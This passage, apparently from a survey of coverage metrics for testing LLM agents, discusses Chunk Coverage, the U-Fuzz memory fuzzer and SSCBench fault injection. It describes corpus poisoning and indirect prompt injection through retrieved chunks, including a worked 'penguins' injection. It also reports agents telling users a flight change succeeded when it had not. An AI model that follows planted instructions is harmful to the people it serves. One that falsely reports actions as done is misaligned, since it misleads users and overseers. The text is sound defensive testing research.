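Kim and colleagues then asked whether the coverage-guided order finds faults sooner. They used the Average Percentage of Faults Detected (APFD), a standard measure for comparing orders of the same tests. *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (2025) gives the formula for n tests and m faults:

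APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TFₘ) / (n × m) + 1/(2n)

TFᵢ is the position of the first test that reveals fault i. Suppose ten tests reveal two faults. APFD is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 0.80 if the faults first appear at tests 1 and 4, and 0.30 if they first appear at tests 6 and 9. A random order averages 0.5 when only one test can reveal each fault, and more when several can.

The survey *Test Case Selection and Prioritization Using Machine Learning* (2021) points out that APFD assumes the tester will run every test. The tests then find the same faults in any order, so a higher APFD means that they find faults earlier, not that they find more.

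The study scored each answer and its retrieved chunks on up to six measures, such as whether the chunks were relevant and whether they supported the answer. A score of zero counted as a failure. The paper reports that coverage guidance improved APFD by a relative 10 to 25 percent over random selection. The largest gain was on VQAonBD, where APFD rose from 0.669 to 0.839, and the smallest in that range was on TAT-DQA, where it rose from 0.558 to 0.616.

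Two of the 29 comparisons fall outside the reported range, both on MIMIC-IV. APFD rose by less than 1 percent for faithfulness, which measures whether the retrieved text supports the claims in the answer, and fell by about 3 percent for the related measure of groundedness. When the stronger GPT-5-mini wrote the questions, coverage guidance beat random selection on every measure.

The definition of a fault favours the coverage-guided order. Two failures count as the same fault if the Jaccard index of their retrieved chunks is above 0.8. Two sets of three chunks that share two have an index of 2/4, or 0.5, so in practice the failures must have retrieved the same three chunks. If ten failing questions all retrieve the same three chunks, then once the first has run, the other nine can't add a chunk or a fault, and the coverage-guided order moves them towards the end. This order would probably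 beat random selection even if failures were unrelated to coverage.

Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with thresholds from 0.6 to 1.0 and found almost no change. This is expected, because two sets of three items can't have an index between 0.5 and 1.

The rule can also count one underlying problem as many faults. On TAT-DQA, it groups 4,651 failures to retrieve anything from the correct page into 2,220 faults, but one weakness in the embedding model could cause hundreds of those faults. Klees and colleagues avoided this when counting crashes by checking which inputs stopped failing after each fix. Testers could similarly change the embedding model or k and rerun the failed questions.

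GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and judged them, so some failures may be judging errors. Kim and colleagues also caution that the results cover only two fields and depend on how they split and embedded the documents.

### Retrieved chunks that the model does not use

A chunk counts as covered once it enters the model's context, but the model may not use it. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing one document at a time and calculating how much less likely the same answer became. With ordinary retrieval, the model received five documents and used about 2.9 on average.

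Small models can fail to use a passage even when it contains the answer. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave such passages to models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models still failed at least 85 percent of the time on questions they couldn't answer unaided, most often by writing something unrelated to the passage.

Asking the model which documents it used isn't a reliable alternative. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to name the document whose removal would most change its answer, and the model was right for only 26 percent of questions.

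Counting only the chunks that affected an answer would be a stricter measure, but it would require extra model runs and access to the probabilities that the model assigns to words. It would still leave a gap in security testing, because a model might ignore a hostile instruction in a chunk during one task and follow it during another. The chunk would count as covered after a single retrieval in either case.

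### Chunks that matter together

Suppose a shop's documents include an old refund policy of 30 days and a new one of 14 days. One test retrieves the old policy and another the new one, so both chunks are covered, but neither test shows which policy the agent follows when it receives both.

Full Chunk Coverage can leave nearly all pairs of chunks untested. If each question retrieves three chunks (k = 3), 720 questions could in principle retrieve all 2,160 MIMIC-IV chunks once each. Those questions would test only 2,160 of about 2.3 million possible pairs, or 0.09 percent.

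In larger collections, tests cover a much smaller share of the possible document combinations. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) calculate that a benchmark with 325,000 documents has about 7 × 10⁹¹ possible sets of 20 documents, but only 3,357 test queries. They also prove that, for an embedding of a given length, a large enough collection has combinations that no query can retrieve. The number of possible combinations is a poor denominator for coverage because it includes some that the agent can never receive and many that no user would need.

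### What goes into the denominator

Many collections contain copyright notices, tables of contents and other boilerplate that users never ask about. If a collection has 1,000 chunks, 400 of them boilerplate, and the tests retrieve 300 of the others, coverage is 30 percent of the whole collection but 50 percent of the chunks that aren't boilerplate. Kim and colleagues accept that some chunks don't merit testing and let the developer decide which ones. But boilerplate that outsiders can edit may still contain a hostile instruction, so a security tester might exclude less than someone checking only answer quality.

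An earlier measure has the same problem. In *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems*, Broestl, Struever and colleagues (2025) calculate how close each chunk is to the nearest test question and average the results. They added a document about birds to a fund prospectus and kept the questions about the fund. The two groups of fund chunks scored 86.5 and 87.4 percent, but the bird chunks scored 43.2 percent and pulled the overall figure down to 66.5 percent. In this case the tests were fine, and the right response was to remove the bird document.

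Their measure also gives credit for closeness to a chunk, whether or not the retriever returns it. In another of their examples, 31 questions scored 69.4 percent on a collection of 415 chunks. If the retriever returned three chunks per question (k = 3), it could return at most 93 different chunks, so Chunk Coverage could not exceed 22.4 percent.

Chunk Coverage depends on the retriever's settings. Raising k, the number of chunks retrieved per query, can only add chunks to each result, so the same tests produce equal or higher coverage. The answers may get worse at the same time. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the retriever found the answer for 72.6 percent of questions at k = 2 and 83.4 percent at k = 5, but answer quality peaked at k = 3.

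Chunk size affects coverage because it determines the total number of chunks. If a 100-page manual has one chunk per page, a question that retrieves three chunks covers 3 percent of it. With two chunks per page, the same question covers 1.5 percent. For these reasons, Kim and colleagues advise against using chunk coverage to compare different configurations. A report that gives a coverage figure should also state the chunk size, k and any excluded material.

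### Documents that arrive after the tests

Kim and colleagues used ordinary questions and documents, with no attacker. The failures in their study were irrelevant passages and poor answers, so the results don't show whether higher coverage helps find indirect prompt injections. A tester could use chunk coverage to check whether the tests have retrieved existing documents from untrusted sources, but an attacker may add new ones later.

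In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds documents to a collection so that the retriever returns them for particular questions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that this may be easy when the collection draws on a public wiki or forum, but may require an insider when the collection is closed.

An attacker can get a document retrieved by adding only a few to a collection. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) targeted one question at a time by adding five documents to a public collection. The five made up 0.10 percent of the first collection they tested and 0.14 percent of the second. When the attacker knew the question, at least one of the five reached the top ten results for every question in the first collection and for 82 to 99 percent in the second, depending on the retriever. The study measured only retrieval,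 so it doesn't show how often a model would follow instructions in these documents.

If earlier tests had retrieved all 5,183 documents in the first collection, adding five more would lower coverage only from 100 to 99.9 percent. Rerunning the old tests might not retrieve the new documents, because the attacker may have aimed them at a question that isn't in the tests.

New documents can also push previously covered chunks out of the results, since each result holds only k chunks. With one retriever that Sung and colleagues tested, the share of questions with a relevant document in the top ten fell from 66 to 55 percent in the first collection. A test that retrieved a useful chunk last month may now retrieve a hostile one instead, while the old report still lists the useful chunk as covered.

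The collection can also change without an attacker, for example when an agent adds to its own memory. A new question can combine stored facts that the tests retrieved only separately. The fuzzer in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) therefore varies both the query and the stored memory.

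## U-Fuzz: coverage of an agent's stored memory

Many agents keep a persistent memory of facts from earlier conversations, which they search when a new request arrives. An agent can misuse this memory even when every fact in it is correct. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (September 2026) introduced U-Fuzz, a fuzzer that looks for cases where the agent misses a correct entry, ranks an outdated entry above the current one, or keeps using an entry after it has been deleted.

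These are mainly reliability failures rather than attacks, since ordinary requests and routine updates can trigger them without anyone planting hostile text in the memory. They can still do harm, for example if an agent sends a parcel to an old address or repeats something the user asked it to forget.

Other studies suggest that such failures are common. Graphiti, one of the four memory systems in the U-Fuzz study, records when each fact became true and when it stopped being true, so outdated facts stay in the store by design (*Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, 2026). But *StaleBench* (2026) found that Graphiti's default search ignores which facts are out of date. In the easier of two tests, the search ranked the current fact first only 34.7 percent of the time. Ranking valid facts first raised this to 83.3 percent.

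Deletion works poorly too. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 135 requests to forget something, such as a home address. No system passed more than 1.5 percent of them, although the test was strict and also required the agent to remember unrelated facts.

### Changing the query or the memory

A U-Fuzz seed consists of a query and a snapshot of the memory. U-Fuzz changes one and keeps the other fixed, then runs the original and changed versions on separate copies of the memory. It can make six kinds of change, called operators. Suppose the memory records that Emma lives in Chicago and Bob lives in Boston, and the original query is "Where does Emma live?"

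| What changes | Example | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Query, same meaning | "Which city is Emma's home?" | Still uses the Chicago entry |
| Query, different target | "Where does Bob live?" | Switches to Bob's entry |
| Query, no stored answer | "Where does Carla live?" | Does not invent an answer |
| Memory, update | Emma moves to Seattle | Ranks Seattle above Chicago |
| Memory, deletion | Remove Emma's city | Stops using Chicago |
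| Memory, unrelated change | Add that Bob likes skiing | Answers as before |

Metamorphic testing judges a system by how two related runs should compare. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, applied it to document collections. They made more than 28,000 altered versions and found that the system broke the expected relation in 4.9 to 10.2 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. U-Fuzz also uses an answer key, which lists the expected answer, the entries that support it and any entries that are no longer valid.

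An update test fails if the results omit the current entry or rank the old one above it, even if the agent answers correctly, so some failures may be harmless. In the StaleBench test, the model that read Graphiti's top five results gave the current value 59.3 percent of the time, although the search ranked that value first much less often.

Before running a test, U-Fuzz checks that the deletion worked and discards the test if the entry is still active, so it looks only for failures that follow a successful deletion. It would miss a problem that Xie and colleagues found in most memory systems, where a user's request to forget something changed nothing in the store. According to *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026), a program can delete a record in Graphiti only by its identifier, which an ordinary user would not know.

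### Mutation coverage

There are endless ways to ask where Emma lives, so U-Fuzz does not try to measure the share of possible queries it has tested. It lists the applicable combinations of a seed, an operator and a target, where the target is the part of the query or the memory entry to change. For each round of fuzzing:

mutation coverage = (combinations that produced at least one valid test that U-Fuzz ran) / (all applicable combinations in that round)

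If each operator in the table above has one target, the Emma seed has six combinations. Running valid tests for five of them gives 83 percent coverage. One valid paraphrase covers the paraphrase combination, and more paraphrases do not raise the figure. Coverage reaches 100 percent if U-Fuzz writes a valid test for every combination and has enough runs left to try them all.

The list is fixed only within a round, because tests that U-Fuzz keeps become seeds in the next round and add their own combinations. If it keeps two tests and each adds six combinations, the list grows from 6 to 18. A campaign that had reached 100 percent coverage would then start the next round at 33 percent, if the earlier runs still count.

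Full mutation coverage also misses any change that the operators cannot make. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. U-Fuzz's update operator replaces one value of a fact with another, so it would not produce this case. The broken leg could even pass U-Fuzz's check for an unrelated change, because the injury and the commute are different facts. An agent that sensibly stopped recommending the bicycle would then fail the test.

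This gap matters because memory systems handle such cases badly. Chao and colleagues ran tests with GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and measured overall accuracy of 8.3 percent for Mem0 and 5.1 percent for A-Mem, two of the other systems in the U-Fuzz study. Zep, from the company behind Graphiti, scored 6.0 percent.

The U-Fuzz study does not report the mutation coverage it reached, so we cannot tell whether higher mutation coverage went with more failures.

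### Three retrieval signals

U-Fuzz uses three signals from the retrieved entries to decide which tests to keep and vary:

- **Coverage:** the test retrieved an entry that no earlier test in the round had retrieved.
- **Novelty:** the top k entries form a new pattern. The same entries in a different order count as new.
- **Divergence:** a paraphrase changed the ranking, although the question still means the same thing.

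U-Fuzz keeps a test if it shows coverage or novelty. Divergence only affects which of the kept tests it varies first. It is 1 minus a score called rank-biased overlap (RBO):

RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹A_d + pᵏA_k

The sum runs from d = 1 to k. A_d is the share of the first d entries that appear in the first d places of both lists, and U-Fuzz sets p to 0.9. Suppose k is 3 and the original query retrieved Emma's home, job and dog, in that order. If no other test has run in this round, three paraphrases would score as follows:

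| Retrieved after the paraphrase | New entry | New pattern | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| home, job, dog | no | no | 0 |
| job, home, dog | no | yes | 0.10 |
| home, job, piano | yes | yes | 0.27 |

A new entry always creates a new pattern, so the coverage signal only raises a test's priority and never keeps a test that the novelty check would have discarded. Divergence is also lower when the top two entries swap places than when a different entry appears in third place, although the swap is closer to the ranking failures that U-Fuzz is meant to find.

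The way U-Fuzz identifies entries can hide some of those failures. Where possible, it identifies an entry by its subject and attribute, so "Emma lives in Chicago" and "Emma lives in Seattle" would both be labeled "Emma, home". If the two records swap places, the pattern stays the same, and retrieving either one counts as reaching the entry.

U-Fuzz records whether each test failed but does not use this result to guide the search. The result depends on the answer key, so if it guided the search, errors in the key could steer the search towards false failures. This is a risk with LoCoMo, one of the study's two benchmarks. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites an audit that found errors in 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 answers, or 6.4 percent. A search that rewarded failures might also keep producing variants of those it had already found. Because the search does not use the test results, it can run on a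 memory that has no answer key, but the tester still needs some way to judge whether each test failed.

### Reaching an entry and finding a failure in it

The researchers tested four memory systems. Mem0 extracts facts from conversations and updates them. A-Mem stores linked notes and revises them as new ones arrive, according to *A-MEM* (2025). Graphiti stores facts as a graph. *Memory OS of AI Agent* (2025) describes MemOS, which has separate tiers for recent conversations, recurring topics and long-term preferences.

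The seeds came from two benchmarks of long conversations, LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S. LoCoMo has ten conversations of about 600 turns each. Each method had 8,000 runs on LoCoMo and 4,000 on LongMemEval-S, and the researchers repeated each campaign three times.

The U-Fuzz paper compares its method with four others. Random mutation changes tests without any guidance. The unguided method lets a language model write and choose the tests, and the judge method has a model pick the tests that seem most likely to cause a failure. The coverage-guided method keeps and prioritises tests only when they reach new memory entries. The tables give the average number of unique failures and, in brackets, the percentage of memory entries that the tests retrieved at least once.

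On LoCoMo:

| Method | Mem0 | A-Mem | Graphiti | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 12.7 (40) | 21.7 (24) | 18.7 (27) | 15.0 (34) |
| Unguided model | 22.0 (47) | 29.7 (39) | 27.3 (35) | 26.0 (45) |
| Model as judge | 23.3 (41) | 35.7 (38) | 23.3 (34) | 25.3 (45) |
| Coverage-guided | 27.7 (59) | 31.3 (54) | 30.3 (47) | 30.0 (65) |
| U-Fuzz, query changes only | 33.0 (57) | 57.0 (51) | 39.7 (42) | 41.3 (57) |
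| U-Fuzz, memory changes only | 27.0 (54) | 48.3 (45) | 51.3 (42) | 27.3 (54) |
| Full U-Fuzz | 45.3 (62) | 73.3 (55) | 62.0 (46) | 53.7 (67) |

On LongMemEval-S:

| Method | Mem0 | A-Mem | Graphiti | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 9.3 (29) | 16.0 (34) | 17.3 (25) | 12.7 (33) |
| Unguided model | 26.0 (42) | 32.0 (42) | 23.7 (34) | 25.7 (44) |
| Model as judge | 21.7 (38) | 39.3 (39) | 32.0 (32) | 23.0 (40) |
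| Coverage-guided | 25.0 (60) | 33.3 (55) | 30.7 (46) | 29.0 (62) |
| U-Fuzz, query changes only | 31.3 (53) | 48.0 (53) | 36.7 (40) | 35.7 (57) |
| U-Fuzz, memory changes only | 28.7 (53) | 45.3 (48) | 42.7 (42) | 26.0 (53) |
| Full U-Fuzz | 40.3 (62) | 66.3 (57) | 53.0 (48) | 42.7 (66) |

The coverage-guided method and full U-Fuzz reached shares of the memory within four percentage points of each other in every column, but U-Fuzz found 1.5 to 2.3 times as many failures. On Graphiti with LoCoMo, the coverage-guided method reached slightly more of the memory (47 percent, compared with 46 percent for U-Fuzz) but found only 30.3 failures, while U-Fuzz found 62.0.

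The version of U-Fuzz that changes only queries provides even stronger evidence that broad coverage is not enough. In all eight columns, it reached less of the memory than the coverage-guided method but found more failures. On Mem0 with LongMemEval-S, the coverage-guided method reached 60 percent of the entries and the unguided model reached 42 percent, yet they found almost the same number of failures.

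Methods with higher coverage still tended to find more failures. Random mutation had the lowest coverage and found the fewest failures in every column. Ranking the four other methods and full U-Fuzz by coverage and by failures on LoCoMo gives a Spearman's ρ of 0.9 for Graphiti and 0.7 for A-Mem. Very low coverage is therefore a warning sign, as it is in ordinary software.

One reason is that an entry, like a chunk, counts as reached after a single retrieval, even if a paraphrased question would miss it or the model fails to use it. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) found that most errors on LoCoMo arose at retrieval. The search returned too little information for 11 to 46 percent of questions, depending on the set-up, while the model had a relevant entry but still answered wrongly for about 4 to 8 percent.

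The second kind of error can be much more common when an outdated fact is also present. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four statements, including the current answer to a question. When they replaced one unrelated statement with an outdated answer, accuracy fell from 100 percent to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8 percent for Qwen3-14B. The current answers were invented and often contradicted common knowledge, which may have made the models more likely to give the outdated ones.

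The U-Fuzz comparison has two weaknesses. The coverage-guided method had the same seeds and budget as U-Fuzz, but the paper does not say whether that method also worked through U-Fuzz's list of untried combinations. Some of the extra failures U-Fuzz found may come from that list rather than from the novelty and divergence signals. The paper also does not define a "unique" failure, so several may share one cause, like the crashes that Klees and colleagues traced to a few bugs.

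### Removing parts and hiding retrieval

Changing the query exposed more failures than changing the memory on Mem0, A-Mem and MemOS, but fewer on Graphiti. The researchers suggest that updates and deletions alter Graphiti's graph and therefore the paths its search follows. The StaleBench result points to a simpler possible cause, because a search that ignores which facts are out of date will often fail after an update.

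Query changes found failures quickly and then levelled off, while memory changes started slowly but continued to find failures that query changes could not. Removing any one of the six operators reduced the total number of failures found. Changing the target mattered most among the query operators, and unrelated memory changes had a comparatively small effect. Removing the feedback signals one at a time showed that coverage mainly helped U-Fuzz reach new parts of the memory, while novelty and divergence helped it find different behaviour among entries it had already reached.

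Many commercial agents do not show which memories they retrieved. To simulate this, the researchers hid the retrieval results of Mem0 and Graphiti and allowed 2,000 runs on LoCoMo, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agents' models. U-Fuzz could no longer measure memory coverage, so it kept tests whose answers differed enough from earlier answers. It still found more failures than random mutation and the unguided model did in all four combinations of memory system and agent model.

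When retrieval is hidden, a tester can see that an answer is wrong but can't tell whether the agent retrieved the wrong entry or misused the right one. U-Fuzz instead compares answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which may also miss small but important differences. For example, "Emma lives in Chicago" and "Emma lives in Seattle" may be similar enough to count as the same behaviour.

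## One set of tests scored by every measure

The published studies apply different measures to different agents, so we can't tell from their figures how much the measures would differ on the same tests. A small invented example can show this. In it, a cookery club's agent has four tools: `search` retrieves text from a collection of 100 chunks, `read` opens a file, `write` saves a note and `send` emails a member. A tester runs three tests, and the retriever returns three chunks in each.

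| Test | Tools called, in order | Chunks retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | search, read | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | search, read, send | 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | search, read, with different arguments from test 1 | 1, 2, 3 |

In test 2, the agent emails a fixed sentence about the date of the next meeting, so nothing it has read goes into the message. The tester has also listed two data flows to cover: text passing from `read` to `send` and from `search` to `write`.

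| Measure | Reached | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| Ordered transitions between tools | 2 | 16 | 12.5% |
| Distinct sequences, by tool name | 2 | no fixed total | |
| Distinct sequences, with arguments | 3 | no fixed total | |
| Data flows | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Chunks | 4 | 100 | 4% |

There are 16 possible transitions (4 × 4), counting repeated calls to the same tool. The tests reached two of them, `search` to `read` and `read` to `send`. The second counts as a transition but not as a data flow, because the email contained none of the file's text.

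Test 3 increases only the count of sequences with arguments. VeriGrey, which includes arguments, would keep it as a seed, while a fuzzer that compared only tool names would discard it. Discarding it would matter little if test 3 only opened a different recipe from the earlier test, but a lot if it opened the list of members' home addresses.

Some measures compare the tools an agent called with the tools its task required. *One Step at a Time* (2026) scores a run by the share of expected tools that the agent called, and treats the run as following the procedure if that share is at least 50 percent. Suppose the user in test 2 had asked the agent to find a recipe, open it and email it to a member. The run would score 100 percent, even though the agent sent the wrong text. An agent that never called `send` would score 67 percent and still pass. The paper acknowledges that the measure ignores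 arguments and outputs, and that a task with no expected tools scores 100 percent. It uses this loose rule because its tasks allow several valid orders and some legitimate early exits.

The 4 percent chunk coverage compares with a maximum of 9 percent, because three tests that retrieve three chunks each can cover at most nine of the 100 chunks. Covering all 100 would take at least 34 tests. For a fixed number of tests, chunk coverage mostly measures how little their results overlap. Kim and colleagues drew random sets of equal size from each of their five datasets and compared coverage with the average overlap between the retrieved chunks. With 50 or more tests in a set, the correlation was strong, averaging about −0.86. This follows almost from arithmetic, since tests that repeat fewer chunks must reach more new ones. The correlation confirms that the measure behaves as intended, but it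 doesn't show that the measure helps find faults.

Suppose the tester adds a fourth test where the user asks the agent to save a note that reads "buy flour". The agent calls `write` once, and tool coverage rises to 100 percent. The other percentages stay the same, because one call makes no transition, the text came from the user and the agent retrieved nothing. A report could truthfully claim full tool coverage even though none of the four tests contains hostile text.

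Covering both data flows would not test an attack either. A member's harmless request to email a recipe to a friend covers the flow from `read` to `send`. A test for indirect prompt injection would also need hostile text in something the agent reads, and an oracle that checks whether each recipient is allowed to receive the data.

Averaging the percentages would hide these differences. The average of 75, 12.5, 0 and 4 is about 23 percent. The note about flour raises the average to about 29 percent, even though both data flows remain untested.

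### The published measures side by side

A coverage percentage depends on who or what sets the total it is calculated from. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeAudit, in which the program that generates the test cases also sets the total. *AgentVigil* (2025) uses a benchmark's list of attack tasks as the total, and *AgentAssay* uses the agent's own list of tools. The table compares these with the other published measures. Its last column shows whether each measure is used to guide the search for new tests, evaluate the finished set, or both.

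| System or paper | What it counts | Who sets the denominator | Access needed | Oracle | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToFu | Code edges in one tool | No fixed total | The tool's code, running | Security checks in fixed code | Steers |
| VeriGrey | New tools, transitions and sequences | No fixed total | A logging wrapper around each tool | The benchmark's handwritten checks | Steers |
| *AgentAssay* | Tools called | Developer, through the tool list | Traces | None for the count | Judges |
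| *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* | Agents, tool links and delegation links | Developer, through the declared structure | Declared structure and traces | None for the count | Judges |
| ChainFuzzer | Tool chains that end in a sensitive operation | ChainFuzzer's code analysis and model filter | Source code and traces | A check for each type of operation | Steers |
| *AgentVigil* | Attack tasks on which an injection worked | The benchmark | Outside content and the result of each attack | The benchmark's success check | Both |
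| SIRAJ | Risk outcomes and planned tool sequences | No fixed total | Tool list and traces | A language model | Both |
| X-AgentRed | Tools called | The simulated environment's tool list | Tool descriptions and traces | Two language models | Judges |
| SafeAudit | Generated cases still unsafe under a benchmark's rules | SafeAudit's generator | The agent's instructions and traces | A language model | Judges the benchmark |
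| Chunk Coverage | Chunks retrieved | Developer, through the collection and chunk size | The retriever's results | None for the count | Both |
| U-Fuzz, mutation coverage | Combinations of seed, operator and target | U-Fuzz, again in each round | Control of the stored memory | An answer key | Steers |
| U-Fuzz, memory coverage | Memory entries retrieved | The memory store | The retrieved entries | An answer key | Both |

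ChainFuzzer, SafeAudit and U-Fuzz each generate the list of items used as the denominator of their own coverage score. A developer's list is more independent of the tests, but its length depends on which kinds of item it counts. The benchmarks in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* contain 47 tools but 403 items to cover, most of which are links, so a tester could call all 47 tools and still leave most of the items untested.

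A tester's access to the agent limits which measures they can use. If the cookery club's tester could see only the agent's replies, they couldn't calculate any of the figures in the worked example. AgentVigil needs less information about a run than any other system in the table.

Whichever measure and oracle a tester chooses, the result also depends on whether each run created the situation the test was meant to examine.

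### Running a test and obtaining evidence from it

Suppose the cookery club's tester adds the harmless instruction about penguins to chunk 57 and runs 20 tests. The traces show that the retriever returned chunk 57 in eight of them, and the agent mentioned penguins in two of those eight. The agent therefore followed the instruction in 10 percent of all the tests, but in 25 percent of the tests in which it received the instruction.

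The 10 percent figure is useful for estimating how often the injection works across this set of questions, but it is a poor measure of the agent's resistance because the injection didn't reach the agent in 12 of the runs. Those 12 runs still tested the retriever, and they count towards tool and chunk coverage like any others.

*GreyZone* (2026) raises the related problem that automated red-teaming services such as Promptfoo and PyRIT may have a record of only part of what the agent did. Anyone evaluating such a service therefore needs to define what counts as a successful attack and what evidence would establish one. In the penguin example, a service that had only the final replies would report 10 percent and could not calculate the 25 percent.

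A security check that never reports a violation is hard to interpret for the same reason. Only 35 of ToFu's 74 checks reported a violation in Ananto and colleagues' study. The researchers explain that their servers rarely contain some of the weaknesses the checks look for. One check looks for unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds stored data in a way that can run an attacker's code. Only about 4 percent of the Python repositories contained the operations this check watches. In the rest, it reported nothing because the code lacked those operations, not because the code handled them safely.

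*Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) separates some of the steps between making a call and using it correctly. Before the experiments, the researchers listed each task's requirements and the valid ways to meet them. They then calculated three scores for each run:

- **Response coverage** is the share of requirements for which a valid series of calls returned something other than an error or an empty result.
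- **Argument coverage** also requires the arguments to meet the task's constraints.
- **Binding coverage** also requires references to be tied to the right things.

No score can be higher than the one before it. If a user makes four requests, a run might score 4/4, 3/4 and 2/4. The total includes only requirements the user has already raised.

These scores show whether the agent obtained and used a tool's results properly, but not when the information arrived. To claim that an agent ignored evidence, a tester needs to know that the agent already had it. ChainFuzzer requires an agent to complete a chain five times in a row, which shows that the chain runs reliably but not when the agent received the evidence.

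### SSCBench: when the evidence arrives

In October 2026, He, Dong and colleagues examined this timing problem in *SSCBench* using fault injection, in which a tester corrupts a tool's result to see whether the agent relies on it.

In the main example, a user asks an airline agent to change a flight. The tool reports success, but the tester has blocked the change, so the reservation stays as it was. In one run, the agent tells the user that the flight has changed and only then reads the reservation. In another, it reads the unchanged reservation first but still makes the same false claim. Only in the second run does the agent disregard evidence it has already seen.

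The researchers record two times in each run. T_E is when valid contrary evidence becomes visible to the agent, and T_S is when the agent first uses the affected fact, whether correctly or not. Each run then falls into one of three groups:

- **Before use:** T_E < T_S
- **Late:** T_S < T_E < ∞
- **Absent:** T_E = ∞, meaning that the evidence never appeared

An agent "adopts" the fault in a run if it treats the false value as true at least once. To claim that an agent adopted a fault despite timely evidence, the tester must show both adoption and T_E < T_S.

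Related information counts as contrary evidence only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the corrupted result, concerns the same item and the same state or request, and is unaffected by the injected fault. It must also be enough for the agent to recognise the contradiction. For example, an agent can use a shop's product record to recognise a wrong size on an order only once it knows which version of the product the order refers to.

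SSCBench uses four kinds of fault:

| Fault | What the agent receives | Where it can find the contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | A return date that is too early | In the same result, which gives the outbound flight |
| PaySource | The wrong type of payment | In the same result, which gives the payment identifier |
| ItemOption | The wrong option for an ordered item | In the product record, once linked to that item |
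| WriteEffect | A report of success for a change that did not happen | In the reservation, if the agent reads it afterwards |

He and colleagues built 30 cases of each kind from the retail and airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. They accepted a case only after recording at least one permitted series of steps that would show the agent the evidence before it used the fact. Every case therefore gave the agent a chance to discover the error, but whether it did depended on its choices.

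The study tested two DeepSeek models, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. A model received the faulty version of a task only if it had solved the normal version. The fault reached the agent in all but two of the 1,191 runs. The main analysis uses the first run of each case with each model and leaves out five runs in which the agent never used the affected fact.

| Fault | Runs | Evidence before use | Late | Absent |
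|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | 149 | 149 | 0 | 0 |
| PaySource | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| ItemOption | 91 | 40 | 49 | 2 |
| WriteEffect | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 |

When the evidence came in the same result as the fault, it always arrived in time, but the agents still adopted the wrong return date in all 149 runs and the wrong payment type in 89 of 150.

With WriteEffect, the agents adopted the fault in 101 of 141 runs, or 72 percent. Contrary evidence appeared in 44 of those 101 runs, but before first use in only 17. Of all 141 runs, 57 had contrary evidence before first use, so the agents ignored timely evidence in 17 of 57 runs, or 30 percent. In the other 84 runs, where the evidence came late or never, the agents adopted the fault every time.

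The same problem affects comparisons between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted the WriteEffect fault in all 30 of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so in one of 29. Luna had the contrary evidence before use in every run, but V4 Pro never obtained it, so the experiment can't show whether Luna responds better to such evidence. Luna's habit of checking is still valuable. He and colleagues recommend reporting the number of runs that support each claim, which would be zero for any claim about how V4 Pro responds to contrary evidence.

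Results for ItemOption also depended on timing. With control cases excluded, the agents adopted the fault in 15 of 25 runs with timely evidence and 32 of 33 with late evidence. The gap remained under a stricter rule for accepting cases, at 6 of 13 and 16 of 16. But the groups are small, and the rate with timely evidence depends on a judgement about which cases to include.

Repeating a test didn't always recreate the same condition. Of the 89 case-model combinations with usable repeats, 11 moved between the three groups. In a separate comparison of 115 runs with and without a cue to reread the reservation after a change, the researchers found that removing the cue reduced the number of runs in which agents reread the reservation from 61 to 18. Runs with timely evidence fell from 54 to zero, while adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. A change to the interface can therefore remove the condition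 a test depends on, although the researchers caution that the comparison does not isolate the arrival of evidence as the cause of the rise in adoption.

A tester who checks only the agent's final message can also miss an error. In 26 of the 27 WriteEffect runs with late evidence, the agent no longer endorsed the false claim by the end, but it had already given the user false information. He and colleagues therefore distinguish between preventing an error, withdrawing it later and repairing its effects. Withdrawing a claim does not undo an email, a payment or a user's decision that has already resulted from it.

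Automated judges struggled with these distinctions. The researchers compared several judges with human labels for 120 faulty runs. A language model that received a description of the fault and the contrary evidence found 83 percent of the adoptions. But it also reported adoption in 16 of the 20 runs it judged in which the agent had not relied on the false value. It seems to have often detected the fault rather than the agent's reliance on it.

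Another judge, AgentRx, found 93 percent of adoptions when the evidence appeared before use and 90 percent when it appeared late, but only 9 percent when it never appeared. An average over all runs would hide this difference. If agents checked their work more or less often, the reported adoption rate could change even if the true rate stayed the same.
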